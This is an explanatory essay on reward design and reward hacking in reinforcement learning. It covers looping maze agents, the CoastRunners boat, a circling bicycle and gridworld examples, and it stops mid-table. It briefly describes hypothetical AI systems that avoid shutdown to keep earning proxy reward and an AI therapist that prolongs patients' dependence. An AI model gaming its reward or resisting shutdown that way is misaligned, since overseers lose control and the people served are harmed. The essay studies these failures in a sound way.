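# Reward design for autonomous agents: why a maze agent can maximise its reward without reaching the exit

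## Rewards, returns and policies in a maze

Reinforcement learning trains a program or robot, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and chooses actions. After each step, a rule written by the designer, called the reward function, gives the agent a number, and training adjusts the agent to make the sum of these numbers as large as possible. Reward design means choosing that rule.

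Suppose a designer wants a robot to leave a maze without scraping the walls. The designer gives a small reward for each step of movement that touches no wall (the glide reward) and a larger one for reaching the exit (the exit bonus), which ends the attempt. After training, the robot takes every corner cleanly but never leaves, because it keeps circling one closed loop of corridor. It has not malfunctioned, since circling earns more reward than any direct route to the exit would. MIT's *Navigation Task* has a similar set-up. It rewards an agent for movement from its starting position, penalises contact with the maze walls, and treats reaching the goal as a separate condition for success.

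### The loop, the policy and the episode

An agent and its environment, meaning everything outside the agent, interact in a repeating cycle. The agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new situation and a reward. The situation at a given moment is called the state. In a simple maze, the state is just the square the agent occupies, and the agent can see which square that is. Real robots have less information. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in a maze may see only what is in front of it, and that the same view, such as a door, can occur in many places that each call for a different action. Such an agent needs some memory of where it has been.

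A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can be a lookup table or a large neural network, and it can involve chance ("at this junction, go left nine times in ten"). An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the agent reaches the exit, fails or runs out of time. In a typical maze environment, published by the AI company InstaDeep, the agent has four actions (up, right, down, left), and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for every other step. By default, the time limit is twice the number of cells in the maze, or 50 steps in a five-by-five maze.

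### The return of one short path

Training compares policies by their return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γ^t r_t

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In an example with a glide reward of 0.1, an exit bonus of 5 and γ = 0.99, the agent leaves a small maze in six moves and touches a wall on the fourth. The last move earns both the glide reward and the exit bonus because it is also a clean step.

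| t | Move | Reward r_t | Weight γ^t | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 1 | up | 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.099 |
| 2 | right | 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.098 |
| 3 | right, brushing a wall | 0 | 0.970 | 0 |
| 4 | up | 0.1 | 0.961 | 0.096 |
| 5 | right, through the exit | 5.1 | 0.951 | 4.850 |

The return is about 5.24, and would have been 5.34 without the scrape. With γ = 0.9, the return for the same path, including the scrape, is only 3.35, because the exit bonus is five steps away and is discounted to 59% of its full size.

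Discounting has two effects, as Murphy explains. It keeps the return finite even if the agent might continue forever, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also gives more weight to early rewards, which generally encourages the agent to finish sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. γ can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 plans as if it had about 100 steps left. At γ = 0 it considers only the next reward. In a maze that gives a reward only at the exit, discounting favours the short route. The glide reward favours longer routes, because every extra clean step also earns a reward. Which route gives the higher return depends on the sizes of the glide reward, the exit bonus and γ.

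When the environment or the policy involves chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The goal is therefore to maximise the expected return, which is the average over those runs. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

### What training does with the return

Training methods differ a good deal but share a principle, which Devidze (2024) describes in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The algorithm changes the agent's parameters so that sequences of actions that yield a high reward become more likely and actions that lead to low reward become less likely.

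In Q-learning, one of the standard methods in Murphy's survey, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. Suppose all estimates start at zero and each update goes half the way. The first time the agent walks through the exit, its estimate for that last move rises from 0 to 2.55, half of 5.1. The estimate for the move before it rises only to 0.05, because the agent updated it while the estimate for the last move was still zero. On a second run along the same path, the earlier move's estimate rises to about 1.34, because the next square now has an action with a high estimate. Over repeated runs, the exit bonus raises the estimates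 of moves closer and closer to the start, and the agent, which picks the action with the highest estimate most of the time, begins to head for the exit.

The same update would spread the value of a circuit just as easily. The calculation represents the exit only by the number 5.1 and takes no account of why the designer put it there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) centres its account of reward failures on the fact that the policy optimises the reward the designer implemented, whatever the designer had in mind.

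### Why the reward carries the whole instruction

In supervised learning, each training example comes with the correct answer. A supervised maze agent would train on thousands of squares, each labelled with the right move. Reinforcement learning has no such labels. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's introductory textbook chapter, *RL intro*, describes a learner that "is not told which actions to take" and must try actions to discover which ones yield reward. An agent that receives a reward of 0.1 learns how well its step scored, but not whether another step would have been better or what the scoring was for.

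A person watching the maze could make up for a careless reward by turning the robot towards the exit when it started its third lap. When an autonomous agent runs thousands of episodes in simulation overnight, or works alone in a building, nobody corrects it step by step, and anything the designer cares about but left out of the reward has no influence on what it learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that earns reward for providing coverage to users on the ground. Its reward has no term for battery use, so it hovers near the users and drains its battery to a dangerous level, which a human pilot would avoid without needing a rule.

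### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The glide reward is a proxy reward, a measurable reward that stands in for what the designer wants. Papers on the subject usually write r* for the true reward, which would score behaviour exactly as the designer would, and r̂ for the proxy that training uses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats the true reward as something nobody can access directly. The proxy is either a handwritten formula or a model that infers people's preferences from their feedback.

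Designers can sometimes reward the real goal directly, but *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why proxies are often unavoidable. Some goals are hard to specify, such as keeping a suitably polite tone in conversation. Others are easy to detect but almost never happen. In the dungeon game NetHack, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back up. A program can easily check for that, but an untrained agent practically never does it, so it would get almost no rewards to learn from if that were the only thing rewarded. Researchers commonly use the game's score instead, which rewards smaller achievements along the way. The glide reward is likewise meant to give a robot that has never seen the exit something to learn from.

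Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, as the robot does on its circuit. An agent can do this without cunning, simply by following its training closely when the reward has a gap in it.

Attempts at an exact definition of reward hacking differ on where the fault lies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* places it in single steps, so that hacking occurs when the proxy reward for some state and action is far larger than the true reward. This fits a sensor fault that gives a thousand points by mistake, but it fits the maze badly because no single step there is rewarded far too much. A clean step that leads nowhere should earn 0 and earns 0.1, and the problem comes from adding up a great many of these small errors.

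Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a better definition in 2022, one that compares whole policies. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates it, a true reward and its proxy are hackable if one policy has a strictly higher return than another under the proxy but a strictly lower return under the true reward. In the maze, the designer prefers "walk to the exit" to "go round the loop", so the two rewards are hackable if the proxy gives the loop a higher return. A theorem shows that proxies seldom escape this condition. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* cautions that hackability describes the two reward functions and doesn't determine how the trained policy will behave. For example, the agent may never find a high-reward loop that the maze contains. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes misspecification, in which the proxy fails to preserve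 the true ordering, from reward hacking, in which optimisation then pushes behaviour towards high proxy reward while the true reward falls.

The fix depends on what the agent exploits. Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward from a loosely constrained environment. If the agent circles because circling increases its reward, the designer has to change the reward. If it reaches the exit by slipping through a wall that the simulator failed to make solid, the reward may be fine and the simulator needs fixing. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together define the task.

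### Two failures that look similar

An agent can also miss the goal even if its reward was correct. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent's skills carry over to new surroundings but its goal does not. They distinguish it from the exploitation of a poor reward.

In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they then placed it at random, the agent ignored it and ran competently to that corner. Training had rewarded the agent for reaching the cheese, but going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same return in every training maze, so nothing in training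 could favour one over the other. A single wrong goal does not fully describe such behaviour, though. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of these networks, trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a five-by-five block in the upper right corner, and found that it headed for the corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others.

A few counterexamples in training may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training mazes have the cheese somewhere else. A mouse that always runs to the corner but is otherwise perfect loses at most 0.01 of its average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can leave the habit in place. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this and tested it in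 mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. Standard training kept producing agents that ran to the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Methods that repeatedly select the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return already worked at 1%, with the reward unchanged.

A designer can tell this failure from reward hacking by recording successes separately from reward, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends anyway. The circling robot earns a high return but rarely reaches the exit, even during training. The mouse does very well on both measures in training, but both drop in new mazes, although it still moves skilfully.

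The other lookalike is an agent that has not learned yet. Devidze notes that an agent which receives no reward has nothing to update on, so it acts at random until it finds some. With a glide reward, however, the robot collects small rewards from its first clean step, so it becomes good at avoiding walls long before it first reaches the exit. Halfway through training it may drift smoothly around the corridors, and an onlooker can't tell it from a robot that has found a loop that keeps earning reward. More training may teach the robot that is still learning to reach the exit, but it will only make the looping robot circle more neatly.

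Watching the agent does not show which of the two explanations is right, but the designer can find out by calculating by hand the return from a route to the exit and comparing it with the return from drifting. If the exit route has the higher return, the agent has yet to discover it, and the designer can wait or help the agent explore. If drifting has the higher return, the reward is at fault. In the small maze above, the direct six-move path has a return of 5.34, which is the first figure to compare with the return from the loop.

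## When circling earns more than reaching the exit

In the small maze, a robot that circles cleanly collects 0.1 at every step and never stops. At γ = 0.99, its return is 0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 10, while the direct path to the exit returns 5.34, so circling earns more. At γ = 0.9, reaching the exit earns more, because circling returns only 1 and even the path with the scrape returns 3.35.

### The threshold

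Let m be the glide reward and G the exit bonus (from here on, G no longer stands for the return). *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, shows that a constant reward of 1 per step, continued forever, has a return of 1/(1 − γ). Circling cleanly is therefore worth

m/(1 − γ)

An agent that walks cleanly to an exit n steps away earns m on each of the n steps and G on the last one, which is worth

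m(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) + γ^(n−1) G

Subtracting the second value from the first leaves

γ^(n−1) [γm/(1 − γ) − G]

The factor in front is positive whatever n is, so the sign depends only on the bracket. Circling wins exactly when

G < γm/(1 − γ)

The threshold does not depend on the distance to the exit. With m = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 99, and the two policies compare as follows.

| Steps to the exit | Leaving, G = 50 | Leaving, G = 150 | Circling |
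|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0 | 151.0 | 100 |
| 20 | 59.5 | 142.1 | 100 |
| 100 | 81.9 | 118.9 | 100 |
| 500 | 99.7 | 100.3 | 100 |

With a bonus of 50, the total reward from heading for the exit falls as the agent gets closer, so an agent one step away turns round. From that last square, it can leave now and earn m + G, or take one more clean step first and earn m + γ(m + G). The extra step gains γm in glide reward and loses (1 − γ)G because the bonus arrives a step later. Here the gain is 0.99 and the loss is 0.50. The agent then faces the same choice, so it delays again. A detour of several steps also earns more than leaving at once, though the difference varies in size.

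Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Speed for Robot Control*, derived the same threshold for robots that have to reach a goal. Their robot receives one reward on the step that reaches the goal and another, r, on every other step, and they conclude that the goal reward must be at least r/(1 − γ). In the gliding maze the last step earns m + G, and substituting that for the goal reward gives the formula above. Below the threshold, they say, the best policy is random everywhere except near the goal, which the robot avoids. Circling is therefore only one possible outcome in the maze, since any endless clean route earns the same reward.

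### Simple repairs and their side effects

An exit bonus above the threshold fixes this in theory, but the threshold depends on γ. It rises from 99 to 999 when γ goes from 0.99 to 0.999, so a designer who raises γ to make the agent more far-sighted in a bigger maze may make it circle again. The advantage of leaving also shrinks as the exit gets farther away. At 500 steps it is about 0.3 on a return of 100, which a learning algorithm with noisy estimates could easily miss.

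A very large bonus causes a different problem. With G = 1,000 and the exit 20 steps away, arriving one step sooner is worth about 7.5, so the agent will scrape the wall seven times to save a single step, even though the designer wanted it to leave without scraping the walls.

A bonus also has no influence on an agent that has never found the exit. Such an agent's behaviour depends partly on its starting estimates. Matignon and colleagues show that if Q-learning starts with estimates below r/(1 − γ), each visit raises the estimates of squares the agent already knows, which makes them look better than unvisited ones. They call the result "moving round in circles". In the gliding maze, r/(1 − γ) is 100, far above the usual starting value of zero, so even with G = 150 the robot may spend its early training going round the first corridor it learns. If the estimates start slightly above 100, they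 fall wherever the robot goes, and it searches the maze systematically. Matignon and colleagues tested high starting values in a 20-by-20 maze with a reward only at the goal, and the robot found the goal sooner in the first trials. They ran no comparison with low values because the robot took too long to reach the goal with them.

The designer can lower the threshold instead of raising the bonus, by giving a penalty c for every step. A clean step then earns m − c, and the threshold falls to γ(m − c)/(1 − γ). With c = 0.6, the threshold is 39.6, so a bonus of 50 is enough.

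Subtracting the same amount from every reward can change the best policy in a task with episodes, such as running a maze, but not in a task that never ends. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets the proof for the never-ending case as an exercise. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, so the order of those values stays the same. The next exercise asks about tasks with episodes. Ending an episode is equivalent to entering a state that yields zero forever, so the agent has a reason to prolong the episode if a typical step earns more than zero, and to cut it short if a typical step earns less.

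Setting c equal to m puts the agent on the boundary. A clean step earns 0 and a scrape loses m, so the designer penalises contact but no longer rewards gliding. Circling earns nothing, so any positive bonus beats it. The drawback is that the agent gets no positive reward until it first reaches the exit, only penalties for contact. JdeRobot's *Migration to RLStudio of basic robot mesh problem*, a project note from a robotics group, describes what can happen as a result. When the robot lost 1 for a crash and the maze reset, it learned to avoid the walls but never reached the goal, whatever the reward there, even though the right policy would have earned the most. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise, it learned the best path.

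Once c exceeds m, every step loses reward, and any way of ending the episode begins to look attractive. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, works through a three-by-four grid with two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1, in which a move goes sideways 20% of the time. The best policy changes with the reward for each ordinary step:

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| above 0 | avoid both exits |
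| between −0.0221 and 0 | head for +1 and take no risk of falling into −1 |
| between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | take the shortest route to +1, at some risk of falling into −1 |
| below −1.6284 | generally head for the nearest exit, even if it is −1 |

The first row is the gliding robot. In the last row, the agent takes a penalty to stop losing more.

In a maze, the bad exit might be a crash. The robot in *Towards Monocular Vision based Obstacle Avoidance through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) loses 10 for a collision, which also ends the episode. That robot has no penalty per step, but suppose a designer combines the collision rule with a net loss of 1 per step and an exit bonus of 50, without discounting. Crashing on the next step gives a total reward of −11. Walking to an exit n steps away gives 50 − n, which is worse than −11 once n exceeds 61. From farther away than that, the best policy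 is to drive into the nearest wall. An agent that hasn't found the exit may learn to crash from anywhere, because crashing is the least bad ending it has experienced.

Another common repair is a time limit of T steps, which keeps the return finite without discounting. Circling then earns mT and leaving earns mn + G, so circling wins when m(T − n) > G. For leaving to win, the bonus must exceed the glide reward for the steps that leaving cuts off. With m = 1, G = 50 and the exit 20 steps away, circling wins by 100 to 70 under a limit of 100 steps, but leaving wins by 70 to 60 under a limit of 60. Distance now matters, and starting closer to the exit favours circling. Under the 60-step limit, an agent that starts five steps from the exit earns 55 by leaving and 60 by circling, so it stays. A shorter limit would fix that, but it might also stop agents that start far away before they could reach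 the exit.

If the agent can see a clock, it can do better than either by circling for 40 steps and walking out during the last 20, which earns 60 + 50 = 110. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* requires the state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, and under a time limit that includes the time already used. In the same square, it may be better to circle early in the episode and leave late in it, but an agent without a clock sees only the square and can't tell which to do.

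A designer who penalises turns to discourage circling will stop a robot from spinning on the spot, but laps can still score well because most of a lap is straight. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada used an evolutionary method, which repeatedly copies and varies the best-scoring controllers, on a small wheeled robot. The score combined speed, straightness and avoidance of walls, and the best robots drove smooth laps of a ring-shaped corridor, which was the intended behaviour. In a second experiment, they dropped the straightness term and noted that a robot could then score reasonably well by spinning far from the walls.

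Penalties used for other robots also allow circling. The 2017 obstacle-avoidance robot earns v cos(ω) per unit of time, where v is its forward speed and ω its rate of turning in radians per second. At ω = 0.3 it would complete a circle every 21 seconds and lose less than 5% of its reward. *TASC* (2026), on a service robot that moves among pedestrians, applies its smoothness penalty only above 0.48 radians per second, so that ordinary turning is not penalised. At that limit, the robot could complete a circle about every 13 seconds without incurring the penalty.

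On a 40-square loop with four corners in the gliding maze, a penalty of 2 per corner lowers the value of circling from 100 to about 80, still well above the 59.5 for leaving with G = 50. The penalty would have to be 10 per corner to cancel the glide reward on this loop, but then a route to the exit with six corners would lose up to 60, more than the bonus. A robot that can reverse may also avoid the penalty altogether by moving back and forth along a straight corridor.

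Paying the glide reward only on squares the agent has not yet visited comes closer to addressing the cause. The 40-square loop is then worth 33 on the first lap and nothing afterwards, so leaving earns more than continuing to circle. But the agent still earns more by taking a longer route, since reaching the exit through 100 new squares is worth 81.9 and the direct route through 20 is worth 59.5. When the exit reward is below the old threshold of 99, the best route out is the longest one that never repeats a square.

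This repair also needs memory, because the reward for entering a square now depends on where the agent has been. A maze of 20 squares has 20 positions but about a million possible sets of visited squares, which gives up to 21 million states. A smaller record can be enough. In *Solving Mazes with Randomized Exits using Memory Augmented Tabular Q Learning*, the state contains only the agent's location and a record of visits to neighbouring cells, and this helped the agent find all the exits. In *Adaptive Policy Switching of Two-Wheeled Differential Robots for Traversing over Diverse Terrains* (2026), the robot earns a progress reward only the first time it enters each smaller circle around the target, so moving away and coming back earns nothing. This rule needs even less memory, just a single number for the smallest circle reached so far.

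The reverse approach is to penalise repeats. *Deep Q-Network Based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Binary Action Agents* (2020) uses an eight-by-eight maze with a penalty of 0.04 for an ordinary move, a penalty of 0.25 for a move to a visited cell and a reward of 1 for reaching the target, so no loop can earn a net reward. But a robot that enters a dead end is penalised for every square on the way back, even though turning back is correct.

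The remaining fix is to let the robot continue after it reaches the exit. If it keeps moving outside the maze and keeps earning m, it loses nothing by leaving, and any positive bonus makes exiting better than circling. The designer must give the bonus only once, or the robot will step back and forth through the doorway. Alternatively, the designer can send the robot straight back to the start each time it exits, so that it runs the maze again. With the exit 20 steps away and G = 50, endless runs are worth about 327, compared with 100 for circling.

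The restart has to be quick, however, or circling will again earn more. Suppose it takes D steps, during which the robot earns nothing. Running the maze then earns mn + G every n + D steps and circling earns m every step, so circling has the higher long-run average whenever G < mD.

### Treating a means as an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a more general account, and its central case is also a valuable goal followed by a long wait. The paper distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because of what they lead to. A reward function should represent the terminal goals, and problems start when it also rewards the instrumental ones.

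Marklund and colleagues' model has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε, so leaving takes about 1/ε steps. The agent then reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. They judge policies by average reward per step. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal averages −1, the worst possible result.

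Now suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives 5, a twentieth of M. Staying there earns 5 per step, while moving on earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The agent stays, and its true average reward is −1. The comparison is the same as in the maze with a slow restart. Each trip to the terminal goal takes 101 steps that the agent could have spent at the instrumental goal, so staying earns more under the proxy unless M is at least 101 times the proxy reward for staying.

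Their general result concerns a proxy that mixes reward with value. The value V of a state is the total reward, above or below the long-run average, that an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows the best policy. A state on the doorstep of a large reward has a high value even if its own reward is negative. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy r̂ conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale or an added constant,

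r̂ = (1 − β) r + βV

where r is the true reward and β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the policy that is best under the proxy has a true average of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough.

This result is less alarming if it requires extreme values of M and ε. The proof assumes that M is above 9/β² and ε is below β/3, so for β = 0.1 it needs M above 900 and ε below about 0.033. A smaller β requires a larger M and a smaller ε. But these bounds are much stricter than necessary. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the instrumental goal is worth 97 more than the common state and only 2 less than the terminal goal. Under the condition for staying, a β of just over 0.02 is then enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal permanently.

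Marklund and colleagues find that the loss is severe when states with high rewards are hard to visit often, and when some states with high value are easy to visit often but give rewards well below the average. The maze exit is an extreme case of the first feature, since reaching it ends the episode. The corridors come close to the second, because the designer cares about clean movement through them mainly as part of getting out, and the robot can keep repeating it. The maze is less severe than the model in one respect, because a lap achieves nothing, whereas each step at the model's instrumental goal does harm.

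People who write rewards by hand often give credit for intermediate steps towards a goal to speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues cite a boat-racing agent and a simulated bicycle that went round in circles for this reason. Their analysis concentrates on rewards that a program learns from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Someone comparing two clips of the maze robot may well prefer the one that ends nearer the exit, because they expect the robot to go on to reach it. The common learning method assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip, so it treats the reward they expect later as reward already earned.

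When each clip is a single step from a shared starting state, the comparisons connect all the states and the data are unlimited, the method provably recovers V itself, up to a constant. This is the case β = 1. In the three-state model with ε = 0.01, the method then produces the worst policy once M exceeds about 1.01, so even a slightly lopsided environment is enough. With longer clips, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value.

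Marklund and colleagues take their real examples from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward gave credit for being at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. It could earn that credit repeatedly, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and collected learned reward without scoring in the game. Sometimes it jumped at the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a separate fault, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

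These games fit the pattern, but they do not test the theorem, which covers only the three-state model. Marklund and colleagues expect the exact formula for conflation to be too strict for real settings and leave a more general theorem to future work. The simple comparison between staying and moving on still applies without the formula, as long as the proxy gives enough reward for a repeatable means and the agent can't repeat the goal.

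Shutdown is a goal of that kind. If a person wants an AI system to shut down and the proxy rewards steps towards shutting down, the system may earn more by staying on and repeating those steps. It would then be staying on because of the reward meant to make it shut down, whereas the usual worry is that a system will stay on to pursue some other goal.

Their other hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so a system with a learned reward for each short success might keep asking for one minute and never more. Marklund and colleagues expect a well-meaning provider to notice and fix this, but they expect the system to then settle on another instrumental goal that also needs fixing. They would prefer a principled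 method to a series of such repairs. Ng and colleagues published one in 1999, called potential-based shaping, for rewards that a designer adds by hand to guide learning.

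## Recorded cases of agents that loop instead of finishing

### A bicycle that lost nothing by riding away

A year before Ng and colleagues published their method, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) described the problem it solves in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They wanted a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a target 1,000 metres away. They used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best available one. An untrained rider has almost no chance of reaching a target that far away, so they rewarded it for driving towards the target but did not penalise it for driving away.

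The bicycle then rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function favoured this. Klassen (2016) quotes this account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on Ng's paper.

They called these their first experiments. Suppose the reward was one point per metre of approach, with no penalty for moving away. On a circle with a 50-metre radius, the bicycle gets 100 metres closer to the target during half of each lap and 100 metres farther away during the other half, so each lap earns 100 points. Ten laps earn as much as riding all the way to the target, and the bicycle can keep circling after that. But each lap is 314 metres long, so circling earns only about a third as much per metre as riding straight. The best policy under this reward would be to ride most of the way to the target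 and then circle there. The bicycle circled near its start, so it had probably learned a way to keep earning reward, but not the best one.

Klassen works through a smaller version, without discounting, in which four positions in a row lead to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 to every move toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. A step forward and back then earns 1 in total, and the agent can repeat it any number of times before collecting the 100. If the designer also subtracts 3 from every step back, the round trip totals −2, the same as before the designer added any guidance.

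About twenty years later, other researchers used newer algorithms to train a single agent to balance a bicycle and steer it to a target without a shaping reward. A better learning algorithm can therefore sometimes make this risky reward term unnecessary.

### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward and assumed it would reflect how well the player raced.

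The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still about 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, where a score like that would normally count as a success. Someone has to watch the boat or record whether it finishes to notice the problem.

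OpenAI suggested several remedies but reported no test of them on this game. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. A person could rate its episodes, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. The agent could also train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. OpenAI warned that an agent trained this way could also learn that leaving the road brings only a small penalty, and may assume the same where it is dangerous.

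Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute the boat's behaviour to bad reward shaping, in which rewards along the way changed the optimal policy. This fits the mathematics, but the targets were already part of the game, and OpenAI did not add them to guide the agent. The same score does little harm with human players, who want to finish anyway.

The loop also depended on the environment, not only on the score. If each target takes p seconds to reappear, three targets can yield at most three hits every p seconds, however well the boat steers. Doubling p would halve that limit, and if the targets never came back, the lagoon would yield at most three hits in total. The reward function doesn't include p or the targets' positions, but both affect whether circling earns more than racing. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of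 the task specification for similar reasons. Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward from a loosely constrained environment, and this case involves both, because a designer could have tried to prevent the loop by changing either the score or the lagoon.

Enemy shields in the strategy game StarCraft II can create the same problem. The shields regenerate after a pause in the fighting, so an agent rewarded for damage may earn more by repeatedly attacking an enemy and backing off than by destroying it. A reward for destroying units avoids this, since each unit dies only once, but the agent receives it much less often.

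### Robots that turned instead of travelling

In one hobby project, a small robot car learned to drive around a flat using a single camera. It moved at a fixed speed of about 40 centimetres a second, and the learning program chose only the steering angle. An accelerometer detected collisions, and the reward consisted only of a penalty for each one. The car first learned to drive in tight circles.

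The builder wanted the car to travel around the flat, but the reward only penalised collisions. The highest possible return was therefore zero, which the car could achieve by circling indefinitely on clear floor. Unlike the boat, which avoided a finish, the car had no destination. The builder added a small penalty that kept growing unless the car drove straight, and limited how far the steering angle could change between camera frames. The car then steered smoothly and generally preferred straight lines, although it still failed to avoid obstacles it had not seen before.

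In *Sight Over Site*, Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) trained a robot in simulation to inspect a target hidden behind an obstacle by moving to where it could see the target. At each step the robot either moves forward by up to 35 centimetres or turns by up to 45 degrees. In the table, θ is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the target.

| Part of the reward | Amount |
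|---|---|
| End of the episode | +10 for seeing the target, −10 for a collision or for running out of time after 100 steps |
| Facing the target | 0.2 cos θ when the robot faces towards it, cos θ (a negative number) when it faces away |
| Progress | 2.5 per metre closer to the best viewing point, −2.5 per metre farther away |
| Every other step | −0.05 |
| Staying put | −0.5 if the robot is within about 9 cm of all of its last three positions |

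The last row describes a repair. During training, Kuhlmann and colleagues saw the robot repeatedly rotating in place until time ran out. They traced this to the reward for facing the target, which the robot earns even when a wall blocks its view.

The robot can't have gained reward by spinning in full circles, because the penalty for facing away from the target is five times the reward for facing it. A full turn loses about 0.25 per step on average. Kuhlmann and colleagues call the behaviour oscillatory, which fits a robot that swings from side to side around the target's direction. Pointing straight at the target gives 0.15 per step after the step penalty. Over 99 steps that comes to 14.85, or 4.85 after the time-out penalty of 10.

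A successful episode earns more, roughly 14 after step penalties. The robot collects 10 for reaching the viewing point and up to about 5 for progress, since the point is typically about two metres away. If the robot rotated under the weights in the table, finishing was still the better policy and the robot had not learned it yet. Driving risked a collision, with a penalty of −10, so turning on the spot was safer. Without the factor of 0.2, pointing at the target would earn about 84 over the episode, far more than finishing, and further training would reinforce it. Kuhlmann and colleagues say they scaled the term down to stop the agent from fitting its behaviour too closely to it.

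With the penalty for staying put, an episode spent pointing at the target earns less than −40. That is worse than a collision, so the penalty could have taught the robot to crash. In the strictest test, which allowed no collisions, the robot still succeeded in 81% of episodes in simulated environments it had not seen in training. Kuhlmann and colleagues also credit the penalty with freeing the robot from other places where it got stuck, but they give no figures for training without it. The penalty requires a short memory, which the robot has because it observes its last three actions.

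The progress term avoids the bicycle's problem because the robot loses as much reward by moving away from the viewing point as it gains by approaching it. The gains and losses therefore cancel around any closed loop.

### A boat race small enough to work out by hand

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a version of CoastRunners simple enough to calculate the reward each policy could get, which has to be estimated in the original game. The track is a ring of eight squares around a central wall. The four corners are plain, and the other four squares carry arrows that point clockwise. The agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 at every step. An episode lasts 100 steps. The designers want the agent to sail clockwise around the track as fast as it can.

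The agent can also step onto an arrow square, step back to the corner and repeat. The table compares the two policies for an agent that starts on a corner.

| Step | Sailing round | Stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | onto an arrow, +2 | onto an arrow, +2 |
| 2 | onto the next corner, −1 | back to the corner, −1 |
| 3 | onto the next arrow, +2 | onto the same arrow, +2 |
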